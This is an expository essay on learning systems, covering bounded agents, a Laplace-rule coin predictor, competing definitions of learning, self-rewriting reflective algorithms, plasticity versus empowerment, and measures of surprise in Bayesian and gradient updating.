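# Learning as a system's change to itself: surprise, reward, convergence and the preservation of constraints

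## What a learning system consists of

Learning is a lasting change inside a system that comes from the system's own experience and alters how it responds afterwards. Psychologists study it in people and animals, biologists look for it in single cells, and computer scientists build it into programs that play games or write text. The change can be in the strength of a connection between neurons, a stretch of DNA, or a number in a computer's memory.

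This makes learning systems harder to reason about than ordinary machines. Testing a pocket calculator shows how it will respond next year, but testing a learning system shows only how it behaves at the time of the test. Mathematicians have found conditions under which a learning system still converges, or keeps a property it had at the start. Most of these results assume that the rule by which the system changes stays the same, but some systems can rewrite that rule too.

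### State, policy and update rule

The most convenient vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies systems that act, receive a numerical reward and adjust. In this field, the agent is the system that acts, and the environment is everything it interacts with. Most of the field's notation describes the environment, but *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes what the agent consists of.

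They begin with an agent at its most abstract: a function that takes the whole history of past actions and observations and returns a probability for each possible next action. No real machine works this way, because the history grows for ever and a computer's memory does not. A real agent has to keep a finite summary of its history and act on the summary. Abel and colleagues call such an agent bounded, and they describe it with four parts, written (S, s₀, π, u). S is the finite set of states that the agent can be in, and s₀ is the state in which it starts. The policy π turns the current state into a probability for each action. The update rule u takes the current state, the latest action and the latest observation, and returns the next state. At each time step t the agent runs through one turn of a loop:

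$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The left-hand expression means the agent draws its action from the policy's probabilities for the current state. The environment then returns an observation, the update rule produces a new state, and the loop repeats.

Abel and colleagues define the state to include everything about the agent: memory, weights (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), other parameters, and even update rules. The procedure that improves the agent's policy is part of u. For example, when a neural network is learning a video game, its weights belong to s, π is the instruction "run the network with these weights on the current screen", and u includes the training step that adjusts the weights. As the program improves, the function π stays the same while the state it is applied to changes. The whole loop is therefore one fixed function,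 which raises the question of whether learning systems differ from other machines at all.

Beyond finiteness, the description requires only that the update rule be deterministic, which excludes systems that change themselves using truly random numbers. This excludes little in practice. Abel and colleagues note that the description covers every agent built so far that has no source of random bits, including DQN and MuZero, two well-known game-playing programs from DeepMind.

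### A calculator, a thermostat and a coin predictor

A fixed-function system's response to a given input does not depend on its earlier inputs. A pocket calculator is a simple example. Someone who clears the display and types 7 × 8 gets 56, whatever they calculated before.

A system can have memory without learning anything. In the simplest thermostat, the state is the latest temperature reading, the update rule replaces the old reading with the new one, and the policy switches the heater on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The state changes all day, but a reading of 18 degrees switches the heater on in the device's tenth winter just as it did in the first. Many real thermostats switch the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leave it as it is in between. At 20 degrees, such a device keeps the heater on if it is already running and off if it isn't, so its response depends on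 one bit of information about the past. The next crossing of either threshold overwrites that bit, and the same temperature with the same heater setting always leads to the same response.

The coin predictor is a small program that observes one coin and gives, before every toss, a probability that the coin will land heads. Its state is a pair of counts, h for heads and t for tails. It starts at (1, 1), with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. The policy divides the count of heads by the total, and the update rule adds one to whichever count the toss calls for:

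$$\pi(h,t) = \frac{h}{h+t}, \qquad u\big((h,t),o\big) = \begin{cases} (h+1,\,t) & \text{if } o \text{ is heads} \\ (h,\,t+1) & \text{if } o \text{ is tails} \end{cases}$$

The update rule here omits the action because a prediction has no effect on the coin. Before any toss the estimate is 1/2. After one head the state is (2, 1) and the estimate is 2/3. A second head raises it to 3/4, and a tail after that lowers it to 3/5. In general, after n heads in N tosses the estimate is (n + 1)/(N + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule of succession. The imaginary tosses are included because, if the counts started at zero, a single head would produce an estimate of 1, as though tails were impossible.

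The question put to this program never varies, and its output does. That is the difference from the thermostat. The program also shows what it means for a state to summarise a history. Three tosses can come out in eight different orders, but the predictor has only four states in which to end up, since it keeps the number of heads and loses the order. A coin that somehow alternated between heads and tails would be perfectly predictable, and the predictor's estimates would hover near 1/2 indefinitely. What a system can learn depends on what its state can hold. (Strictly, counts that grow without limit break the requirement of a finite set of states. A version with two 32-bit counters has at most 2⁶⁴ states and satisfies it, provided that the designer decides what happens when a counter is full.)

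### Rival definitions of learning

Whether the coin predictor or the thermostat learns depends on the definition of learning, and the fields that study learning have never agreed on one. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collected dozens of definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning.

The definition that computer scientists quote most comes from Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997). A program learns from some experience, with respect to a class of tasks and a measure of performance, if its performance on those tasks improves with the experience. For a program that plays checkers, the measure might be the share of games it wins and the experience might be the games it has played. The definition is appealing because anyone can run the test, but the result depends on the measure and the task. Suppose the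 coin predictor is measured by how close its estimate is to the coin's true chance of heads. On a bent coin that lands heads four times in five, the estimate improves over a long run of tosses. On a fair coin, the starting estimate of 1/2 is exactly right, and the first toss makes it worse whichever way it falls. The same program therefore passes Mitchell's test on one coin and at first fails it on the other. A program that picks up a bad habit from bad examples also fails, however much it has absorbed.

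Improvement alone is also too weak a test for learning. Witten and Frank's textbook *Data Mining* (2005) uses a broader version of Mitchell's definition, under which things learn when they change their behaviour so as to perform better in future. The slides for the book include the question of whether a slipper learns. A slipper softens with use and fits the foot better. Mitchell's definition excludes it only because that definition is restricted to computer programs.

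Psychologists tend to look at the cause of a change and not at its quality. De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors (2013), in *What is learning?*, define learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. By a regularity they mean anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as a repeated stimulus or an action together with its result. This condition rules out a case that caused problems for simpler definitions. When a loud bang makes a person jump, experience has changed behaviour, but hardly anyone would call the jump learning. Under this definition it isn't, because a single bang is not a regularity. If repeated bangs make the jumps smaller, the person has learned. The definition also separates learning from growing up. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and the reflex later disappears. Its disappearance counts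 as learning if repeated touching caused it, but not if the brain would have dropped the reflex anyway. An experimenter could in principle find out which by varying how often the palm is touched.

De Houwer and colleagues say explicitly that the change need not be an improvement. A person who has picked up a fear of some animal from other people's frightened faces has learned, whether or not the animal is dangerous. This is an advantage over Mitchell's test. Read literally, however, the definition seems to include some fatigue. A muscle that tires after a thousand presses of a lever also changes an animal's behaviour, and it does so because of a repeated action, which De Houwer and colleagues count as a regularity. The definition is also limited to living organisms, though De Houwer has since dropped that limit. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition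 of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, he described learning as a change in the way any system responds to its environment.

De Houwer and colleagues define learning by changes in behaviour because, they argue, nobody yet knows exactly what changes inside an organism when it learns or how to detect it. That is a strong objection to defining animal learning as an internal change, but it mostly doesn't apply to machines, because anyone can open the coin predictor and read its counts. An internal definition also helps explain what psychologists call latent learning. In 1930, for example, Tolman and Honzik reported that rats which had explored a maze without food showed no sign of having learned anything, but found the food unusually quickly once there was some. De Houwer and colleagues can identify this as learning only after the behaviour has changed. In terms of state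 and policy, the early exploration changed the rats' state, but the policy gave no different actions for the new state until food appeared.

*Learning Outside the Brain* (Gunawardena, 2022), a survey of learning in cells and organs, opens with the loosest of the common definitions: a persistent change in behaviour in response to the same stimulus. The coin predictor satisfies this definition and the thermostat does not. But a thermostat with a weakening spring also satisfies it if the heater that used to come on at 19 degrees now comes on at 17, and so does the baby whose reflex has faded on a genetic timetable. Both qualify because the definition doesn't specify the cause of the change or its value.

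Gunawardena offers it only "for now" and later replaces it with a definition in two parts. The first is an increase in the mutual information between the states of the environment, X, and the states of the system, Y:

$$I(X,Y) = \sum_{x,y} \Pr(x,y)\,\log \frac{\Pr(x,y)}{\Pr(x)\Pr(y)}$$

This quantity is zero when an observer can learn nothing about the environment from the system's state, and it rises as the two become linked. Suppose someone hands the coin predictor either a two-headed or a two-tailed coin, with equal chances. Before the first toss the state is (1, 1) in both cases and the mutual information is zero. After one toss the state is (2, 1) or (1, 2), which identifies the coin, and the mutual information is one bit. Gunawardena's second condition is that the stored information can influence later behaviour, as the counts do. He adds it to exclude systems that are merely acted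 on by their surroundings, and he illustrates it with jet lag. A new day–night cycle acts on a traveller's body, and the body's state comes to reflect local time. He counts this as learning because the recovery resets the body clock, which then guides behaviour.

The two-part definition can apply to very simple systems. Many bacteria cut segments out of the genetic material of an invading virus, store them in their own DNA and use them to recognise the virus when it returns. Gunawardena considers this a clear case of learning in a single cell. He is also prepared to find some learning in the processes that keep conditions in the body steady, which makes even the thermostat look like a borderline case. He accepts this, and prefers a scale measured in bits to a sharp line between systems that learn and systems that don't.

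### Change with a direction

Wear, noise and forgetting all change a system, sometimes permanently. Suppose the coin predictor's counts are (3, 2), so its estimate is 0.6. If an electrical fault flips one bit in the first counter, the 3 becomes 67 and the estimate jumps to 0.97, although nobody has tossed the coin. If the power fails instead, the counts return to (1, 1) and the estimate falls back to 0.5. The estimate changes in both cases, but the program has learned nothing about the coin.

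To handle such cases, Barron and colleagues use a general concept of learning that they believe most researchers share, "structured updating of system properties based on the processing of new information". This definition excludes changes caused by wear and faults. An animal that walks slowly after spraining an ankle, for example, has changed its behaviour without processing any information about the world. But the definition does not specify which way an update should go. A predictor that added one to its count of tails after every head would process information in a structured way, and its estimates would get steadily worse on any bent coin.

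To tell good updates from bad ones, a designer needs a quantity that the updates tend to improve. The standard choices are surprise for systems that predict and reward for systems that act. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to what then happened, and a predictor learns by changing so that later events surprise it less. Reward is a number the system receives at each step, and the system is built or trained to raise its long-run total. Surprise also has a long history in the study of animals. As Gunawardena recounts, the psychologist Leon Kamin showed in the 1960s that an animal which already responds to one signal of a coming event does not develop a response to a second signal presented alongside it, even though the second signal and the event occur together every time. The first signal already predicts the event, so the event does not surprise the animal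 and its responses do not change.

An update rule can have a direction even if some updates make the estimate worse, as the first toss can in the fair coin example. The direction appears in the average. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely, the average squared distance between the predictor's estimate and the true chance of heads is 1/(6(N + 2)) after N tosses. This average starts at 1/12, falls to 1/18 after one toss and keeps falling.

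People often call such a system goal-directed. A textbook chapter titled *Learning* defines its subject as "deliberate or directed change" that lets a system do better at later tasks of the same type. "Deliberate" implies an intention, but "directed" need only describe the effect of the update rule, and the mathematics of learning requires a system to be goal-directed only in that sense. Gunawardena writes that learning gives a machine agency "in the form of goals and purposes", and perhaps it does in richer systems. The coin predictor's estimates improve on average even though it consists only of two counters and an instruction to add one, none of which stands for a goal.

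## Whether a learning system is more than a fixed function

The coin predictor's estimate changes after every toss, but its instructions stay the same. A sceptic can argue that its learning is therefore only an appearance, because the program is one fixed function and only its input changes. The argument is mathematically correct, but how much we can conclude from it about learning depends on what counts as the function's input.

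### The case that nothing new happens

One natural way to picture a learning program is as two programs, one that acts and one that rewrites the first. An engineer could build the coin predictor this way. The acting program would start as the single instruction "answer 1/2". If the first toss landed heads, the rewriting program would replace that instruction with "answer 2/3", and after a second head, with "answer 3/4". In this version the policy itself seems to change with experience.

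Abel and colleagues accept that the picture can be convenient, but point out that a function that updates the policy can always be made part of the update rule. For the coin predictor, the engineer moves the current instruction into the state, next to the counts. The policy is then fixed as "carry out the instruction stored in the state", and the update rule is fixed as "adjust the counts and store the matching instruction".

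Folding also works when the way of learning seems to change. Suppose the predictor should treat its first hundred tosses equally, and after that shrink both counts by one per cent before each addition, so that old tosses gradually lose weight. A single, longer rule can do both if a third counter tracks the number of tosses. If that number is below a hundred, the rule adds one; otherwise, it shrinks both counts and then adds one.

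The sceptic can even remove the state and map each history straight to an estimate, which turns the coin predictor into a table:

| Tosses so far | Estimate for heads |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| heads | 2/3 |
| tails | 1/3 |
| heads, heads | 3/4 |
| heads, tails | 1/2 |
| tails, heads | 1/2 |
| tails, tails | 1/4 |

Anyone could print this table before the first toss, and no toss would change it. A table for every history of up to 20 tosses has 2,097,151 rows, while the two counters give the same outputs with 231 states. On the sceptic's view, the state is just a compressed form of the table, and learning is just moving from one row to another.

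### What the folding leaves out

The table takes the whole history as its input. A user of the program supplies only the latest part of it, such as a sum typed into a calculator or a request for an estimate. If h is everything that came before and x is the present input, the two descriptions are related by

$$f_h(x) = \lambda(h, x)$$

Here λ is the sceptic's table, which never changes, and f_h is the map from present input x to output after history h. In a calculator f_h is the same for every h, which makes it a fixed-function system. In the coin predictor x is always the same request, but f_h returns 1/2 on one occasion and 2/3 on the next. The folding argument proves that λ is fixed, but λ is fixed in the calculator too, so this can't determine whether a system learns. A laptop's circuits also stay the same when it installs new software, and few people would conclude that its behaviour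 never changes.

The line between a system's history and its present input is partly a matter of choice. For example, a language model with frozen weights is a fixed function of the whole conversation, but its answer to the same question can improve as the conversation goes on.

The distinction matters most to someone testing the system, because a test measures f_h for the history so far, and the user will later meet f_h for a longer history. Suppose a tester examines the coin predictor after 100 tosses, half of them heads, and finds an estimate of 0.5. If the next 300 tosses all land heads, the estimate rises to 0.87. The tester needs the update rule to work out how fast the estimate can change, because the test result alone sets no limit. Under this rule, the first of the 300 tosses moves the estimate by less than 0.005.

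The sceptic could reply that the tester should have examined λ, which does not change. In principle that would settle everything, but the number of histories doubles with each toss, reaching about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for 100 tosses. Nobody can test them one by one, so anyone who wants to know how a learning system will behave later has to reason about its update rule.

The final behaviour also depends on data that the designer has never seen. Suppose one copy of the coin predictor gets a coin that lands heads four times in five, and another copy gets a coin that lands tails four times in five. After a long run, the first copy's estimates are close to 0.8 and the second's are close to 0.2. Both copies have the same code, so nobody could work out from it which copy would end up where. In a sense the designer wrote every row of the table, but the coin flips determine which row applies.

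### Programs that rewrite their own text

Programs that change their own instructions as they run are a possible exception to the folding argument. In 2000 the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich published a general definition of a sequential algorithm, one that works in steps and does a limited amount of work in each. He remarked there that when an algorithm seems to change its program, the changing text is only part of the data, and "the real program does not change". Schewe and Ferrarotti (2020), in *Behavioural Theory of Reflective Algorithms I*, call this only partly correct. The real program still needs a way to turn data into runnable instructions and back, which Gurevich's definition doesn't cover.

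They therefore extend the definition to what they call reflective algorithms, which can change themselves. Four postulates define the class:

- Sequential time: the algorithm starts in an initial state and moves from each state to a next one. Gurevich's version needs no change here, because an algorithm always has a finite description, which can be part of the state.
- Abstract state: besides its ordinary data, each state S contains a representation of an algorithm, A(S). All initial states contain the same algorithm, and later states can have a larger vocabulary.
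- Background: the algorithm has the basic tools it needs to edit itself, including a supply of unused names. An operation called "raise" turns stored text into an expression that can be evaluated, and "drop" turns an expression into stored text.
- Bounded exploration: a finite list of expressions, the same for the whole run, determines what happens in every step, provided that the expressions are evaluated twice.

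The second postulate gives the next state as

$$\tau(S) = S + \Delta_{A(S)}(S)$$

where Δ is the set of changes that the algorithm stored in S makes when it runs on S. For an ordinary algorithm the formula is the same with a constant A in place of A(S).

A three-line program shows how this works. The first two lines are essentially an example from *Towards an ASM Thesis for Reflective Sequential Algorithms* (Ferrarotti, Tec and Turull Torres, 2016), a program that grows forever. The third line stops the growth by removing the line that causes it.

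```
1   f := g
2   add "+ a" to the end of line 1
3   if f > 10, replace line 2 with "do nothing"
```

All three lines run at the same time, using the values and the text from the start of the step. Suppose g is 5, a is 3 and f starts at 0.

| Step | Line 1 as it runs | f afterwards | Line 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f := g | 5 | unchanged |
| 2 | f := g + a | 8 | unchanged |
| 3 | f := g + a + a | 11 | unchanged |
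| 4 | f := g + a + a + a | 14 | do nothing |
| 5 | f := g + a + a + a + a | 17 | do nothing |

At the start of step 4, f is 11, so line 3 disables line 2, the rule that had been changing the program. Line 2 adds its last "+ a" during that same step. From step 5 onwards, the text stays the same and f stays at 17.

The example also shows why the double evaluation is needed. In step 2, the first evaluation of line 1's right-hand side yields only the text "g + a", and the second turns that text into the number 8. If the list of expressions were evaluated only once, two states with the same program but different values of a would look identical, even though they give f different values. "Drop" prevents the opposite mistake. Line 2 has to store the text "g + a" because, if it stored the number 8, later changes to a would no longer affect f.

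Schewe and Ferrarotti then describe a machine that works this way, the reflective sequential abstract state machine. It keeps its program in a single location called self, as a tree with one branch for the vocabulary and one for the instructions. In each step, the machine takes the instructions from self, raises them, runs them and makes all resulting changes at once, including any to self. If two instructions edit separate parts of the tree in the same step, as lines 2 and 3 do in step 4, the machine combines the edits.

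They prove that every machine of this kind satisfies the four postulates. They also prove the harder converse, that every algorithm satisfying the postulates has a behaviourally equivalent machine, however the algorithm represents itself. The two are equivalent if their ordinary data match at every step and their stored programs treat those data in the same way, even if the program texts differ. Ferrarotti and colleagues had only conjectured such a result, for an earlier set of three postulates. Anyone who wants to know what step-by-step self-rewriting can do to ordinary data can therefore study this one type of machine.

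The proof also partly supports the sceptic. In the machines that Schewe and Ferrarotti construct, the stored program always has two parts that run in parallel. One part handles the ordinary data and may differ from state to state, while the other does all the rewriting and is the same in every state. One rewriting rule is enough because there are only finitely many patterns of equality among the expressions on a finite list, and the rule needs only one case for each pattern.

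The three-line program is easy to fold as well. Another program can produce the same numbers without editing any text if it computes f := g + k × a, with k starting at 0, and raises k by one in every step up to and including the first step that begins with f above 10. One of Schewe and Ferrarotti's own examples finds out whether a set has an even number of elements by writing itself a separate "add one" instruction for each element and then running those instructions. They concede that ordinary counting would do. Their theory defines precisely what it means for a program to rewrite itself, but it doesn't refute the folding argument. Its postulates also don't require the rewriting to improve anything, so a reflective algorithm need not be a learning one.

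Ferrarotti and colleagues also describe a milder case, which they call partial reflection. For example, one database machine follows a fixed sequence of actions but writes its own queries. To count the elements in its database, it tests whether there is at least one, then at least two, and so on until the answer is no. The coin predictor built as two programs is similar, with a fixed loop around an instruction that keeps changing.

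### Whether interaction exceeds a Turing machine

In a reflective algorithm, the next state depends only on the current one, so the initial state determines the whole run. A learning system, however, receives new data as it runs. Some computer scientists have argued that receiving input during a run makes interactive systems more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

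Peter Wegner argued in a 1997 article, *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms*, that interactive systems can do more than algorithms. A textbook Turing machine receives all its input at the start and delivers its output when it halts. An interactive system can receive input that depends on its own earlier outputs and on events in the world that no algorithm describes. Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann made the idea more precise in 2001. They considered systems that run without end and whose parts change in ways nobody programmed in advance, and compared them with interactive Turing machines that receive "advice". Advice is extra information from outside the machine, and it may be information that no algorithm could produce. With the right advice, a machine can solve problems that no ordinary Turing machine can.

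Michael Prasse and Peter Rittgen replied to Wegner in 1998 that his notion of computability differed from the classical one, and that Church's thesis still held. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute any function that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure.

The coin predictor shows why the two sides can both seem right. If the coin is truly random, with probability one no Turing machine could print its endless sequence of tosses, because there are far more such sequences than programs. The predictor's estimates are also an uncomputable sequence, since each rise or fall reveals a toss. Yet the predictor only adds one to a counter. The map from history to estimate is computable, and the unpredictability comes entirely from the coin. Similarly, when a system receives advice, the additional power comes from whoever or whatever supplies it.

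The remaining dispute about computability is therefore an empirical one, about whether any source could supply useful answers that no algorithm can produce, such as a reliable list of which programs eventually halt. A random coin cannot do this, and nobody has built a source that can. The rest of the disagreement is about modelling. Wegner had good reason to say that a function from one complete input to one final output poorly describes a system that runs for years and affects what it meets next. Abel and colleagues avoid this problem, without claiming any extra computing power, by describing the agent and the environment as two functions of the history that respond to each other in turn.

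### Plasticity measured in bits

Learning systems and fixed functions could also differ by degree. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure how strongly an agent's observations influence its actions, and they call this quantity plasticity. When each observation comes just before an action, the plasticity over n steps in a given environment is

$$I(O_{1:n} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(O_{1:i};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

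This sum is called directed information. Each term is the number of bits that the observations so far reveal about the next action to someone who knows the earlier actions. Abel and colleagues generalise it so that the observations and actions can come from different stretches of time. They also define plasticity relative to a set of environments as the largest value that any environment in the set produces.

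If the coin predictor's estimates count as its actions, ten tosses of a fair coin give ten bits of plasticity, because each toss is equally likely to move the estimate up or down. With a coin that lands heads four times in five, each toss gives about 0.72 bits. An agent has zero plasticity everywhere if its actions depend only on its own past actions, or only on how much time has passed. This includes a program that changes its answers on a timetable, however much they change.

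With a two-headed coin, the predictor's plasticity is zero even though its estimate climbs from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and onwards, because every toss was certain in advance and so carries no information. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. They argue that such an environment could not have turned out differently, so there is nothing for the agent to respond to. They also suggest that a version of the measure based on the agent's memory would avoid the problem, since an agent that forgets may find even a deterministic environment unpredictable. This doesn't help the coin predictor, whose counts are as predictable here as its estimates. Adding a two-tailed coin to the set of environments doesn't help either, since the measure takes the larger of the two coins' values and both are zero. Treating the earlier case, in which someone hands over one of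 the two coins at random, as a single environment does help, because the first toss then gives one bit.

A high score doesn't show that a system learns, either. To prove that plasticity can reach its upper limit, Abel and colleagues use an agent that simply repeats each observation back as an action. That agent is a fixed function, and with a fair coin it scores ten bits in ten tosses, the same as the coin predictor. To separate the two, one can hold the latest observation fixed and measure how much the earlier ones still reveal about the action:

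$$I(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid O_i)$$

This quantity is always zero for the agent that repeats its observations. It is about 2.6 bits for the coin predictor's estimate after the tenth toss of a fair coin. For a thermostat that leaves its heater unchanged when the temperature is between two thresholds, it is at most one bit if the action is the heater's setting. Even this quantity measures only how far the past affects present behaviour, so it would be just as high for a predictor that updated its counts in the wrong direction.

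Plasticity has a counterpart called empowerment, which measures how strongly an agent's actions influence its later observations. Abel and colleagues show that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. This holds because agent and environment are both functions from a history to the next signal, so swapping their names turns the formula for one quantity into the formula for the other. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, the influence of Bob's bets on Alice is both his empowerment and her plasticity. The equality also means that an agent can have low plasticity because its environment gives it no information to learn from, not because of a fault in the agent.

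The agent's own plasticity and empowerment compete with each other. Over a given stretch of time, the two add up to the total information that its observations and actions share. That total can't exceed what the signals are able to carry, so over n steps

$$\text{plasticity} + \text{empowerment} \;\le\; n \cdot \min\{\log |\mathcal{O}|,\ \log |\mathcal{A}|\}$$

where |𝒪| and |𝒜| are the numbers of possible observations and actions. (For the stretch from step a to step b, Abel and colleagues write b − a in place of n. That is one step too few, and it would make the limit zero for a single step.) A coin predictor watching a fair coin is at one extreme. Its plasticity takes up the whole limit of one bit per toss, and its empowerment is zero because the coin does not respond to predictions. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent only if both quantities are above zero, in which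 case the coin predictor would not be one.

They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the far-left room, a coin toss decides whether the light is on, and the lever does nothing. The lever's influence grows from left to right, until in the far-right room it controls the light completely. The mouse gets the most new information to react to in the far-left room and the most control in the far-right room. If the coin's bias slowly drifts, a mouse that stays in the far-right room can never detect the change.

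The theorem limits only the sum of plasticity and empowerment, so an agent far below the limit can raise both at once. The limit also applies only when both are measured over the same period, so the mouse can watch the light on the left first and use the lever on the right later.

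## Changes that reduce future surprise

A predictor's average surprise shows whether its updates go in the right direction, which a high plasticity score doesn't show. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprise of one bit, one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of three bits, and one that the predictor had ruled out has infinite surprise. Because of the logarithm, the surprise at a sequence of tosses is the sum of the surprises at each toss. Machine-learning researchers call this measure of surprise log loss.

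### The part that learning can remove

Even a perfect predictor of a random coin has some surprise at every toss. Let P(x) be the true probability of an outcome x, and Q(x) the probability that the predictor gives it. The average surprise per toss then splits into two sums:

$$\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)} \;=\; \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)} \;+\; \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy floor. It contains only P, so nothing that the predictor does can change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predictor from the source, written D(P‖Q). It can't be negative, because ln z never exceeds z − 1 and therefore

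$$\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-1\right) = 0$$

The divergence is zero only when Q equals P. Learning can remove this second part and nothing else.

For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the numbers are:

| Estimate for heads | Average surprise (bits) | Entropy floor | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 10/12 | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.026 |
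| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.469 | 0.208 |

If nine of the first ten tosses land heads, the coin predictor's estimate rises from 0.5 to 10/12, which removes 95 per cent of the surprise that learning can remove. Progress is slower after that, and the average divergence after a large number N of tosses is about 0.72/N bits. The last row shows the effect of overconfidence. An estimate of 0.99 misses the true chance by 0.09 and an estimate of 10/12 misses it by 0.07, but the divergence for 0.99 is eight times as large because each of the rare tails then carries 6.6 bits of surprise.

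A predictor may also be unable to reach the floor. For the alternating coin mentioned earlier, the floor is zero, but the coin predictor keeps only counts, so its surprise stays at about one bit per toss however long it runs.

### Bayes' rule and the gradient step

Bayes' rule works on a belief b(θ), which gives a weight to every possible bias θ of the coin. When an outcome o arrives, the predictor multiplies each weight by the probability that this bias gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one:

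$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{\Pr(o \mid \theta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\theta)}{\Pr(o)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the predictor gave to o overall, so a bias gains weight exactly when it gave o a higher probability than that. A head multiplies the weight of each bias θ by θ, and a tail multiplies it by 1 − θ. If all biases start with equal weight, then after nine heads and one tail the weights are proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ), and the weighted average of θ is 10/12. The coin predictor gets the same answer by adding one to a counter, so its update rule is a compact form of Bayes' rule.

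The second standard update needs no belief over all biases. The predictor stores one number w, turns it into an estimate p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and after each toss moves w a little in the direction that would have lowered the surprise. The slope of the surprise (in natural logarithms) with respect to w is p − o, where o is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A step against the slope gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(o - p)$$

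where α is the step size. With α at 0.5 and w starting at zero, two heads raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.56 and then 0.62, and a tail lowers it to 0.54. The coin predictor moves further on the same tosses, to 0.67, 0.75 and back to 0.6. For the coin with a true chance of 0.9, the average step is α(0.9 − p), which points towards 0.9 from either side. Engineers use the same step for neural networks, where w is a long list of weights.

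The two updates differ mainly in how much a new toss counts. The coin predictor's rule is equivalent to

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \frac{o - \text{old estimate}}{h+t+1}$$

The fraction 1/(h + t + 1) is the learning rate. It is 1/3 for the first toss and about 1/1,000 for the thousandth. After many tosses, one more barely changes the coin predictor's estimate, whereas a predictor with a constant rate keeps reacting to each toss. Which behaviour is better depends on whether the coin stays the same.

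### Surprising data and changed beliefs

Two tosses can be equally surprising but change a predictor by very different amounts. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, distinguish two established measures of surprise. Shannon surprise, the quantity used so far, is −log Pr(o) and measures how unexpected the datum o is. Bayesian surprise measures how far the datum moves the predictor's beliefs, and is the divergence D(b_old‖b_new) between the beliefs before and after it.

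When the coin predictor is new, a head has a Shannon surprise of one bit and a Bayesian surprise of 0.44 bits. After 998 tosses of a fair coin, half of them heads, the next toss is just as hard to predict, so another head still has a Shannon surprise of one bit. But the predictor learns almost nothing from it, so its Bayesian surprise is about 0.0007 bits.

Faraji and colleagues also derive an equation that connects the two. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and averaging over the old belief gives

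$$-\int b_{\text{old}}(\theta)\,\log \Pr(o\mid\theta)\,d\theta \;=\; \underbrace{-\log \Pr(o)}_{\text{Shannon}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(b_{\text{old}}\,\|\,b_{\text{new}})}_{\text{Bayesian}}$$

The left-hand side is the outcome's surprise under each bias, averaged over the biases. For the new coin predictor, it is 1 + 0.44 = 1.44 bits.

Faraji and colleagues see drawbacks in both Shannon surprise and Bayesian surprise. Shannon surprise is high for any improbable event, including parking next to a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate, but a driver who expected no particular car feels no surprise. A system can compute Bayesian surprise only after it has updated its beliefs, so it can't use this measure to decide how large the update should be. Faraji and colleagues add that an electrical brain response linked to surprise appears within 400 milliseconds, which they take as a sign that the brain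 evaluates surprise before it learns. This timing is weaker support than their argument about Bayesian surprise, since a brain might revise a belief in less than 400 milliseconds.

Their own measure, confidence-corrected surprise, is the divergence between the current belief and the belief that someone with no prior opinion would form from the new datum alone. Suppose four candidates are competing to run a company. One colleague gives three quarters of his belief to the first candidate and one quarter to the second, and an uninterested colleague gives a quarter to each. If the second candidate wins, both have a Shannon surprise of two bits. On the confidence-corrected measure, the first colleague is 1.19 bits more surprised than the second, because he was committed to an opinion.

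### Noise or a change in the source

Suppose the coin predictor has seen 89 heads and 9 tails, so its estimate is 0.9, and the next toss lands tails. If the coin is the same, the estimate should fall only to 0.891. If someone swapped the coin for one of unknown bias before that toss, the first 98 tosses are irrelevant and the estimate should be 1/3. The surprise is identical in both cases, so surprise alone can't determine the size of the update.

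Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, work out the correct compromise for a source that changes abruptly. At each step the source keeps its old parameter with probability 1 − c, or draws a new one at random with probability c. They define the Bayes factor surprise as

$$S = \frac{\Pr(o \text{ under the initial belief})}{\Pr(o \text{ under the current belief})}$$

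and prove that exact Bayesian updating always takes the form

$$b_{\text{new}} = (1-\gamma)\,b_{\text{integrate}} + \gamma\, b_{\text{reset}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{cS}{1-c+cS}$$

Here b_integrate is the ordinary Bayesian update of the current belief, and b_reset is the belief after forgetting everything except the latest observation. The weight γ is the probability, given the new observation, that the source has just changed.

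With c at 0.01, the tail in the example has probability 0.5 under the initial belief and 0.1 under the current one, so S is 5, γ is 4.8 per cent, and the estimate falls to 0.864. If the predictor had instead seen 989 heads and 9 tails, S would be 50, γ would be 34 per cent, and a single tail would lower the estimate from 0.99 to 0.77. For a predictor that expects heads and tails equally, every toss has an S of 1 and γ stays at one per cent, although each toss has one bit of Shannon surprise.

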